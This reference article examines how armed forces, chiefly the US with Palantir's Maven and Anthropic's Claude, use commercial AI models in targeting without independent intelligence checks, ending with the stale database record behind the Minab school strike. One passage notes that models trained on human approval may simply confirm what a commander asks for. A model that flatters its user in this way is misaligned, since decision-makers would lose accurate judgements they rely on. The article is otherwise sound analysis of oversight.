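# Military purchase of commercial AI models for operational decisions without independent intelligence checks

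## What an intelligence staff does, and what a purchased model replaces

Armed forces now buy artificial intelligence (AI) models from private companies and use them to summarise intelligence, propose targets and draft plans. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic to build the company's language model, Claude, into Pentagon systems. CBS News reported that the contract ended after the two sides disagreed over who had the final say on restrictions. A *vendor's model* is any model that a private company builds and updates and that an armed force uses under contract or licence. It typically works inside a *decision-support system*, software that gathers data and offers options or recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person.

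Commanders have traditionally relied on an *intelligence staff*, the people and procedures that collect, compare, grade and challenge information before a commander acts on it. The danger arises when the commander takes the model's output as the answer and no such staff checks it. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, months after the strike on a school in Minab during the US war with Iran, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

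### How information reaches a commander

US doctrine divides intelligence work into six kinds of operation, from planning and direction to evaluation and feedback (Congressional Research Service, 2024). In practice, roughly five people handle a piece of information in turn.

Intelligence work begins with tasking, in which the commander and staff turn their concerns into questions and rank them, because no force has enough satellites, aircraft or linguists to answer everything. Guidance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, makes this ranking the basis for allocating both collectors and the people who process what they collect. Voss (2025), a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law) that commanders' priority questions rarely include civilian buildings,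 so less collection goes to them.

Collection comes next, and every kind has its own weaknesses. A photograph captures one moment and cannot show the inside of a building, and a blurred vehicle in it may be a missile support truck or a large civilian van. An intercepted conversation reveals at best what the speaker believes. Human sources may lie, and an enemy can plant false material in public sources.

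Specialists then process the raw take: they translate, decode, measure and sort it. (The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* has a broader meaning for "processing", which there includes the analysis as well.)

*All-source analysis* means judging a question by comparing several kinds of evidence. In an example from Voss, an intercepted signal suggests a military radar, and imagery confirms it and fixes its position. Public information shows that an aid group often hands out food nearby on a certain day of the week, and an intercept or a human source indicates that the radar will move away from civilians within a couple of hours. Together these reports make a case for waiting that no single report would make.

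Dissemination delivers the finished judgement, with its degree of certainty, to the people who need it, and their follow-up questions start the process again. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine, *Intelligence*, describes evaluation and feedback as running continuously alongside the other steps.

A language model can help with nearly every step of intelligence work, including translating quickly, sorting thousands of messages and drafting reports. The risk is concentrated in analysis, because a fluent summary of one source looks much like a comparison of several.

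### Target vetting

Proposed targets go through an additional check called *target vetting*, which reviews whether the intelligence behind them is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), a 230-page manual, gives a detailed public account of the US procedure. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described the manual soon after its disclosure.

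Under the manual, a command sends a batch of about 20 candidate targets to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. The agencies review nine elements of each file, including the target's identity, location, function and sourcing. Each agency then votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. They normally have 10 working days, or 48 hours if the command can justify the hurry. An agency with no original reporting of its own on the target must abstain and state why. If an agency does not reply, the command may not record that as an abstention, and someone must tell the commander that the vote is missing.

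*Validation* is a separate step in which operations officers and lawyers assess whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. They rely on the vetted description of the target, so if a building is listed as an army depot, the lawyer judges the strike as one on an army depot.

Commands set their own limits on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Within those limits, a target goes back for vetting only if somebody has observed a significant change in its function. This is a weakness in the procedure, because a *stale record*, a database entry that was once right but no longer describes the place or unit it names, can go uncorrected for as long as nobody looks.

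The 2016 manual also lets commanders skip vetting, with a warning that doing so may greatly increase their risk. In later doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) went further and reserved vetting for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of mischaracterisation or of having both civilian and military uses. They had a decent reason, since the agencies can review only so many files and vetting every target would leave less time for the high-risk ones. But the commander has to identify those targets before vetting starts, using the same files, and a stale record can make a high-risk target look ordinary.

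POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes* quotes 2018 joint doctrine, which applies "the same general standards for target intelligence diligence and rigor" to fleeting targets as to planned ones. That text is no longer the latest. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026, which opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

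### What the standards require, and what a model supplies

US intelligence analysts work under written rules that grew out of two failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the prewar estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes led Congress in 2004 to require regular evaluation of how analysts reason and express doubt. The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive sets five standards, and the fifth contains nine more on tradecraft. The table compares the standards most relevant to purchased models with what a language model's answer usually contains.

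| Standard | What the analyst must do | What a language model's answer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Identify the sources and describe their quality, including age and possible deception | Citations, if the platform attaches them; seldom a grade of each source |
| Uncertainty | Use one of seven fixed likelihood bands and explain the basis | Words such as "likely", with no fixed percentage behind them unless someone has tested the model |
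| Fact and judgement | Separate reported information from assumptions and conclusions | A separation on request, which itself needs checking |
| Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible rival explanations | Plenty, on request |
| All available sources | Use all relevant information and work with collectors to fill gaps | Only what its training and the connected databases contain |
| Independence from policy | Keep the judgement free of any audience's agenda | No career to protect, but the developer's training and the user's wording shape the answer |
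| Clear argument | Put the main message first and support it | Nearly always |

Models do best on standards that a reader can check in the text, such as clarity and a list of alternatives, and worst on those that require outside work, such as calling the collector or asking how old a photograph is. A commander who judges an answer by how well it reads is not checking the standards on which models do worst.

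The rule on uncertainty shows the difference. When a US analyst writes "likely", it means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and the analyst must explain where the doubt comes from. A model can produce the same word, and it might deserve more trust than the analyst if testers had scored it against thousands of known outcomes. But someone has to run that test on the kind of questions the commander asks, and *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes the shortage of good data in warfighting as a fundamental limit on models there.

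Analysts' independence from policy depends partly on an ombuds, an official whose only job in ODNI is to protect objectivity. Analysts who believe a superior has distorted a judgement can complain to the ombuds in confidence. Pressure on a model is less visible. Developers train models partly on human approval, which can teach them to agree with whoever is asking, and a commander who asks a model to "confirm that this is a depot" already pushes it towards that answer.

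These standards do not make human staffs reliable. The first version of the directive, in 2007, did not define "confidence", and the National Intelligence University found that agencies then used the term inconsistently. Voss cites the misidentification of an aid worker as an Islamic State member before a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Investigators attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. The standards do require analysts to write down their reasoning and cite their sources, so that colleagues can challenge them.

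### Who answers for a purchased system

An analyst who breaks a standard can be identified and answers to a supervisor. In a purchased system, the same responsibility is spread over four layers, and a wrong answer passes through all of them. For example, a model might tell a commander that a walled compound is an army depot, when the army left years ago and traders now run a market there.

The error starts in the data. In the database behind the 2016 manual, each controlled record belonged to a "responsible producer", the only office with authority to change it. Anyone else who spotted a mistake had to submit a change request. So a government office is responsible for the record, and a company that reads it cannot correct it itself.

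The next layer above the data is the integrating platform, the software that connects databases, maps and models on one screen. Palantir builds the main US example, the Maven Smart System. The builder and the government office that accepts the platform determine which databases the model can reach and whether the screen shows a record's date. Hiding the date makes the depot error harder to catch, even though every word on the screen matches the database.

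The developer is responsible for how the model was trained, how it generally behaves and what changes in each update, but may never see the classified questions users ask.

The user is responsible for the strike. Voss quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the law of attack, under which commanders cannot have personal knowledge of every target but are still responsible. They must call for more information when in doubt, "even if there is only slight doubt".

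Even if everyone in this chain did their job properly, the commander could still strike a market. Grossman and Goldman observe that computing infrastructure, model-building and operations usually belong to different units, and that in armed forces those units are likely to be isolated from one another. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the Pentagon's chief AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the major commands, which would put staff between these layers. The commander would still need an analyst to check the particular compound, because a team that evaluates software does not do that.

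### Why the answers are opaque

A language model stores what it learned in training as billions of numbers and writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. Nobody can reliably trace a finished sentence back to the training documents that produced it. Many platforms reduce the problem by fetching relevant records and giving them to the model, which then cites them. These citations are useful because they show which records the model received, but they don't prove that the answer rests on those records or that the records are true. If the user asks the model to explain its answer, it generates the explanation in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), an Italian Army major's study of AI in planning, lists this "black-box opacity" among the technology's main risks.

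Updates make this worse because the same question about the same compound may get a different answer from the new version, and trials of the old version don't establish how the new one behaves. The platform's builder can cause a similar shift by changing the standing instructions that accompany each question. Directive 203 requires analysts who change a major judgement to make clear what new information or reasoning led them to do so, but a software update doesn't come with an explanation for each answer it changes. Declining updates doesn't solve the problem either because, as Grossman and Goldman note, training takes months and many models are already out of date on current events.

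A weak human report often looks weak because the translation is rough, the source hedges or a date is missing. A language model's fluent prose hides these signs. Grossman and Goldman observe that outright errors keep the nuance and grammatical flow of correct answers. The same is true of thinly sourced claims. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires US analysts who substantially change the description of a source to flag and justify the change. A model that turns "an untested source claims" into "reporting indicates" makes such a change without flagging it.

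Human judgement is also opaque, but a commander can ask an analyst what evidence would change her mind and then send someone to look for it.

### Why a summary is not a second source

An *independent check* uses evidence other than the record or model under examination. A small calculation, using only illustrative numbers, shows why independence matters so much.

Take the walled compound again. Before opening the database, the staff puts the chance that a compound like this is military at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. The database lists 80 per cent of real military compounds as military. It also lists 10 per cent of civilian compounds that way, mostly through stale records. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

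odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if military ÷ chance of the evidence if civilian)

For the database entry, the odds are now 1/4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.10) = 2, or 2 to 1. The probability that the compound is military has risen from 20 to 67 per cent.

Now a model reads the entry and writes that the compound is an army depot. It would write the same sentence from that entry whether the compound held shells or vegetables, so for a staff that already knows the entry, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67 per cent. A reader who mistakes the summary for a second report multiplies the odds by eight again and gets 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, without any new evidence.

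A fresh satellite image, by contrast, is a test because it could either raise or lower the probability that the compound is military. Suppose guard posts and army vehicles are visible at 75 per cent of military compounds and 15 per cent of civilian ones. If the image shows them, the 2 to 1 odds rise to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent. If it does not, the odds are multiplied by 0.25 ÷ 0.85, about 0.29, and the probability falls to 37 per cent.

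The evidence is slightly weaker if the commander sees only the summary and never the entry. If the model misreports one entry in twenty, in either direction, the ratio drops from 8 to 5.5 and the probability from 67 to 58 per cent. Summarising can lose information about the compound but cannot add any, so asking a second company's model to read the same entry does not help.

A model that examines the new image itself does contribute evidence, but somebody needs to measure its error rate. The image is also independent only if whoever reads it has not relied on the database, since an analyst who already expects a depot may mistake crates of fruit for ammunition. The abstention rule in US vetting applies the same logic, because an agency with no reporting of its own could only repeat what is already in the file.

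### Oracle use and the three routes to it

*Oracle use* means acting on a model's output as an answer, without checking it against evidence the model did not supply. An analyst who has a model sort ten thousand messages, then reads the important ones and compares them with imagery, is not engaged in oracle use. A commander who opens the record the model cited, finds that it matches and approves the strike still is, because opening the record can reveal a misquotation but not that the record is out of date. The term applies whether or not a human signs off on the decision. Whether officers actually defer to machine advice is a question for experiments.

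The temptation to rely on calculations without checking the data is older than language models. Gallitelli retells an apocryphal story in which Pentagon officials in 1967 feed a computer every number they have on ships, tanks and ammunition and ask when they will win in Vietnam. They return after the weekend to a card that reads "You won in 1965." Behind the joke was the real practice of counting enemy dead, in which units inflated the counts to please their superiors and headquarters then did careful arithmetic on the results.

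A force can lack the necessary checks because it never had the staff, cut the staff, or bypasses the staff to save time. This three-way division is this reference's own and does not come from doctrine. It is useful mainly because the remedies differ.

A small army or a newly formed unit may have no analysts who can compare imagery with intercepts, and a vendor's model may be the best source it has ever had. Because the model could be a real improvement for such a buyer, the missing check is easy to overlook. Allies that rely on the buyer's intelligence are exposed to its errors too. Voss cites a RAND Corporation finding that in the 2017 battle for Raqqa, Syria, the local partner force probably had weaker collection tradecraft than the US-led coalition, which might have left US forces open to faulty intelligence or manipulation.

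When a force cuts its intelligence staff, the posts go but the procedures stay in the manual, so the force still looks protected. The cut saves money in the next budget, but its harm doesn't appear until the first bad record. The people who leave are the ones who would have noticed the model's mistakes, and training their replacements takes years.

A force that bypasses its staff has analysts but does not wait for them. An assessment that takes ten working days, or even 48 hours, is slow compared with a model's answer, which arrives in seconds. Voss accepts that some decisions cannot wait, and asks only that commanders know what they give up when they choose the quick assessment over the coordinated one. A commander can end this practice with a single order, but cannot fix the other two shortages that way. It is also the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the organisation chart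 looks complete. In practice the shortages overlap, because a staff that has lost half its people answers late, which gives the next commander a reason not to ask.

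## The Maven Smart System and Claude in Venezuela and Iran

US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the 2026 war against Iran, has an intelligence directorate, targeting lawyers and the other staff that doctrine calls for. It also has Palantir's Maven Smart System, which lets a user find a target and order the strike. Outsiders still disagree about how much of the work in Iran was done by the staff and how much by the software. Most of the argument is about Anthropic's model, Claude.

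### From drone footage to a program of record

*AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) describes Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, as a narrow experiment to help analysts make sense of drone footage. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had flown more cameras than it had trained people to watch, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The early software used computer vision (models trained to find objects in images) to show analysts where to look.

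Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over soon afterwards and built a much broader platform around the object detector. In 2022 the Pentagon split the programme. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) kept the computer vision, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions.

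In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million, initially for five of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a single bid for it. That September Palantir announced another contract, worth up to $99.8 million, that opened Maven to all the armed services. A year after the first award, the Pentagon raised that contract's ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). By mid-2026 the government had committed about $329 million of that. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

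Maven had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, over twice as many as in January. By September 2026 the number had passed 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All the combatant commands now use it, and the Pentagon is adding logistics and budget data (Defense One, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its licences on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

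In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would bring Claude to classified networks through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer that connects Maven to language models. No other leading AI developer had its models on those networks then, so Claude became Maven's language model more or less by default. By early October 2026, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude after a dispute over contract terms, according to a BBC report summarised in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

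On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of September. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), this status brings a dedicated line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's project to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders.) Feinberg also moved Maven's administration from the NGA, an intelligence agency, to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is not an intelligence agency.

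Emelia Probasco of CSET told DefenseScoop that Maven had no formal training because it was not yet a program of record, and the services tend not to organise training until a system becomes one. She also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure. If she is right, tens of thousands of people were using the system, some of them in a war, before the services had a standard way to teach them its weaknesses.

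### What a user does, step by step

Suppose that a missile launcher drives out of a shed somewhere in Iran.

Ordinary software does the first job, bringing the data feeds together. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and the number has since grown. Video, radar, intercepts and documents arrive in formats that were not designed to be combined on one map, so most of this work is plain engineering. It saves a lot of time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before such tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

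A computer vision model then detects the launcher. It scans the video and draws a yellow box around anything it classifies as a potential target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label in the same window. Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, said at the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that detecting, classifying and tracking objects is still the core of the system. He added that it was fair to ask how much of the rest is AI and how much is just correlating and fusing data.

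Next, a person turns the detection into a candidate target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this publicly in March 2026. A few mouse clicks mark the object as a detection, which then moves into a workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

A moving launcher is a *dynamic target*, which operators find during the fighting. The base it came from would be a *deliberate target*, which staff select and review beforehand. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (CENTCOM is Central Command) describes this slower process, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist. An intelligence directorate uses satellite images, intercepts and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.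 A building can be in that database for years without any AI model having analyzed it.

Target vetting should come between nomination and approval, but neither DefenseScoop's nor CSIS's account of the demonstrations mentions it. The demonstrators may have left it out, since a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's video didn't show everything Maven does. Still, when Stanley says that users go from identifying a target to striking it "all from one system", he is measuring the time spent on the screen. A completed strike form doesn't help an outside agency find new evidence about a building any faster.

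To match a weapon to the launcher, Maven lists the aircraft and other forces nearby and ranks them by time to strike, distance and fuel. These calculations don't require a language model. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with the available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike. A language model can help with the written plan. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven can draft summaries and possible courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out a mission.

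A human decides whether to approve a target. Shanahan said this decision usually falls to a three-star component commander, such as the officer in charge of the air forces in a theatre. For a dynamic target, the process can take under ten minutes. He worried that reviewers might start rubber-stamping targets if headquarters keeps pressing for more.

After the strike, the user watches the same feeds to assess the damage. Defense One points out that Maven's tools for this are older than language models. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that with Claude added, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If so, an error in a damage report can carry over into the next target list before anyone has looked at the site again.

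This is how the work is supposed to be divided. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, it remains unclear how closely people supervised each step in Iran.

### The raid on Caracas and the air war on Iran

On 3 January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* states that the military used Anthropic's tools to plan the raid, and that the company's officials learned this only afterwards. CSIS cites reports that Claude ran through an unspecified Palantir system, which may or may not have been Maven. None of these accounts specifies the tasks Claude performed, which could have ranged from translating intercepts or summarising the habits of Maduro's guards to drafting the plan itself.

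The Iran campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, is better documented. It began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 8 April the White House put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Stanley has said publicly that the force "leveraged" Maven for these missions. Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) reports that he stated under oath in June that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, confirmed in March that his staff were using "a variety of advanced AI tools".

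Officials have confirmed that Maven was central to the campaign but have said much less about Claude. The government acknowledged in March that its forces were still using Claude in the war, but almost all accounts of what Claude did there come from unnamed sources. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026), a note for journalists from the war's first week, said that the Pentagon had not explained how it used the model.

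The pace of the strikes is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because the 2003 force reached almost half this pace without Maven, far more than a tenth. The tenfold figure may instead describe how fast a staff can process targets. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again.

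If Stanley's 96 hours were the first four days of the war, the official totals imply that US forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, about 330 a day over the next three, and about 325 a day over the remaining 34. A force that began with a list prepared long before would be expected to produce this pattern of one large spike followed by a steady rate, though limits on aircraft and munitions could also produce it. The widely quoted first-day figure is probably the least useful evidence of whether AI was finding new targets. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that the pressure comes later, after two weeks or so, when the prepared list runs down and commanders start demanding more targets.

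Breaking Defense obtained figures showing that classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next. Maven's peak daily count of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads or writes, rose by 4,425 per cent, to about 45 times its earlier level. At one point it reached roughly 20 billion tokens a day. Divided among 100,000 users, which is probably more than Maven had that spring, this would be 200,000 tokens each, not far below the 250,000 that Breaking Defense gives for a heavy individual user who has AI write code. Part of the total probably came from automated agents rather than people typing. Even so, the military was clearly using language models heavily during the war.

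### What did Claude do?

The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that the Washington Post's sources said the system, meaning Maven with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates for them and ranked them by importance. Later writers have been less careful. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Their version credits the targets to Claude rather than to the whole platform, and raises the figure from hundreds to one that matches the number of targets US forces actually struck.

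A Wall Street Journal report is more direct evidence because it is about Claude itself. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Journal as saying that Central Command used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". "Target identification" could mean proposing a new target or using reports to work out what a building already on a target list is. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, relays reports that the Pentagon was also using AI to evaluate whether strikes were legal, but it does not tie that work to Claude.

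Albergotti (2026) gives a narrower account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor article based on former officials and people familiar with the campaign. Claude scans and summarises documents and feeds the results into Maven, which suggests targets and helps users rank them. Albergotti adds that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, while the fixed sites in Iran came from lists the US military had built over decades.

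Defense One goes further and calls Claude an add-on that Maven could do without. Its first reason is that Maven's main functions existed before language models did. Its second is that, according to Joshi, Claude helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and does not recommend targets. The first reason shows that Maven can work without Claude, but it is weak because a staff can come to rely heavily on a tool that it once managed without. The second would be decisive if it were right, but it rests on one journalist's understanding of a classified system.

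Other evidence points to a role between summarising and picking targets. Sean Batir, formerly the NGA's chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and that they can find patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections. The Pentagon's spokesperson also mentioned courses of action. The claimed fivefold gain in speed seems unlikely to come from better search alone.

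Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, may explain why the accounts differ. It describes several tools that run on language models, including one for analysing uploaded documents, one that provides assistants loaded with an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic, which lets people who can't write code build and release their own functions. With tools like these, Claude would have more than one role. An analyst in one headquarters might have used it to condense intercepts while a targeting officer in another built a function that sorted candidate targets by priority. The Post's sources and Semafor's could then both be describing what they saw.

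On present evidence, Claude very probably summarised intelligence on a large scale and drafted at least some plans. It may well have ranked targets for some users. The idea that it found the first day's targets has little support, since most of them were probably on file before the war.

There is also some doubt about which model the military used. An AFP report in Dawn says that it used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the strikes on Iran. The report draws on Stanley's sworn statement, in which he says that Grok is already in use within Maven and praises the efficiency it brings. The passages AFP quotes do not say that Grok was in use there during the 38 days of bombing. The government filed the statement to defend xAI's data centre against a lawsuit over its gas turbines, so it had good reason to stress the military's need for Grok. Claude is the only language model that CSIS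 names as having worked inside Maven.

Several kinds of record would settle most of this. The best would be Maven's logs for the campaign, showing each question that users put to a language model, the answer and the time. Investigators could then check how many target files contain text or rankings that a model produced. Dates would be a simpler test, because a target that entered the database before November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks, can't have come from Claude. The functions that users built in Maven Logic would show whether anyone had set up automatic ranking. Records of how often reviewers rejected suggestions would also help, because a rejection rate near zero would mean either that the suggestions were excellent or that reviewers barely checked them.

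The Pentagon and Palantir hold these records or could assemble them. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask how extensively his department had used AI in the strikes. When Breaking Defense asked what the activity in Maven had produced, the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran.

The answer matters less to the danger of oracle use than the heated argument suggests, because even a model that only summarises can pass on an outdated record. Ranking adds another problem: reviewers who are short of time start at the top of a list, so the order of the targets also determines which ones they examine while they are still alert.

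### What commanders say they gained

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the cell in Iraq had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes.

That is an enormous saving in staff, even if the comparison favours Maven, since an exercise involves no enemy fire. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives no error rates for either cell. The effect on accuracy depends on how the freed staff are used. A commander could assign some of them to check targets against fresh evidence, or a budget office could conclude from the same result that the army no longer needs them.

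Klare reports that, according to Cooper, AI tools searched huge volumes of data within seconds during the war and helped leaders to "cut through the noise". Stanley told a Washington conference in September that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with the detections already marked, according to Defense One. Faster imagery helps with checking as well as striking, but only if somebody has time to compare it with the file.

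The most specific claim came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. He told a Senate committee on 12 May that a small team had built an AI tool on the first day of the war, when they saw that Reaper drones and other aircraft were at risk. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reports that intelligence about threats often arrives as Top Secret, a level that crews can't receive in the cockpit. People used to need 20 to 30 minutes to convert it to the lower Secret level and pass it on. The tool's software "bots" now do this in two to three seconds.

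Conley said he had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. He did not give a number, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because nobody knows which crews would have flown into danger without the warning. But the mechanism is plausible, since a moving threat can be somewhere else after half an hour. Seck does not identify the tool as Maven or Claude.

Warning drone crews is also a good job for a machine that people don't check every time. Conley described the humans as "on the loop", meaning that they supervise the process without handling each message. A false warning about a missile battery sends a crew on a detour. If the tool misses a battery, the crew is roughly where it would have been under the old system, provided that nobody has come to treat the lack of a warning as proof of safety. Neither kind of error is as minor in a target list. A warning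 tool's success is therefore a reason to buy more warning tools, but it is weak evidence that a commander can trust a model to propose what to bomb.

### What the vendor could not see

An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that their chief worry was that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. Validation would mean running Claude on many past cases in which investigators later established what each site was, then counting how often it listed a civilian building or missed a military one. The test would need the same kinds of records that Central Command uses, including their gaps and outdated entries. Those records are classified, so Anthropic could hardly run it without the government's help.

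Anthropic also had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. It can study how Claude behaves in general, and developers can often learn what goes wrong for ordinary customers from complaints and usage data, but they don't get that feedback from a classified network. If Claude had repeatedly left the dates out of intelligence summaries, Anthropic might not have heard about it, and the next version might have had the same fault.

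In June 2026, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about Claude's part in the missile strike on a school in Minab. He said, "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used", according to The Next Web (2026). He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought its principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". Without knowing exactly how the models were used, he had limited grounds for either claim. He could reasonably infer from US policy that an officer had approved the strike, but he could not have known whether that officer had looked at anything except the screen.

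The Pentagon knew what its officers were asking the model, but it had not built the model and depended on the developer to explain it. Stanley says that his office diligently tests its algorithms, though he has not published results for target lists. A former senior military official who worked on putting AI into combat units told Washington Technology that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI cannot give units the support they need to understand when the tools work. The official guessed that if any company staff were on site to help the day-to-day user, there might be "only one or two of them".

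## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike published by Just Security, a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. They had relied on an old record that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base. The United States has not formally accepted blame, and the Pentagon has not published its full inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from satellite images, survivors and unnamed officials.

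### How the record went stale

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls had been decorated in blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

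Information about the school had been publicly available online for years, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had classified the building as military, which may have been correct at the time. A former senior defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate buildings as possible targets years in advance, under several layers of oversight. After that, nobody necessarily looks at the entry again until a commander considers a strike.

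In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and logged the change in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. At least one other intelligence database was also not linked to the official one.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. The DIA, which runs it, is years late in replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Congress's audit office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Users had already seen the effects in the mid-2010s, when some target data in Syria was 10 or even 20 years old.

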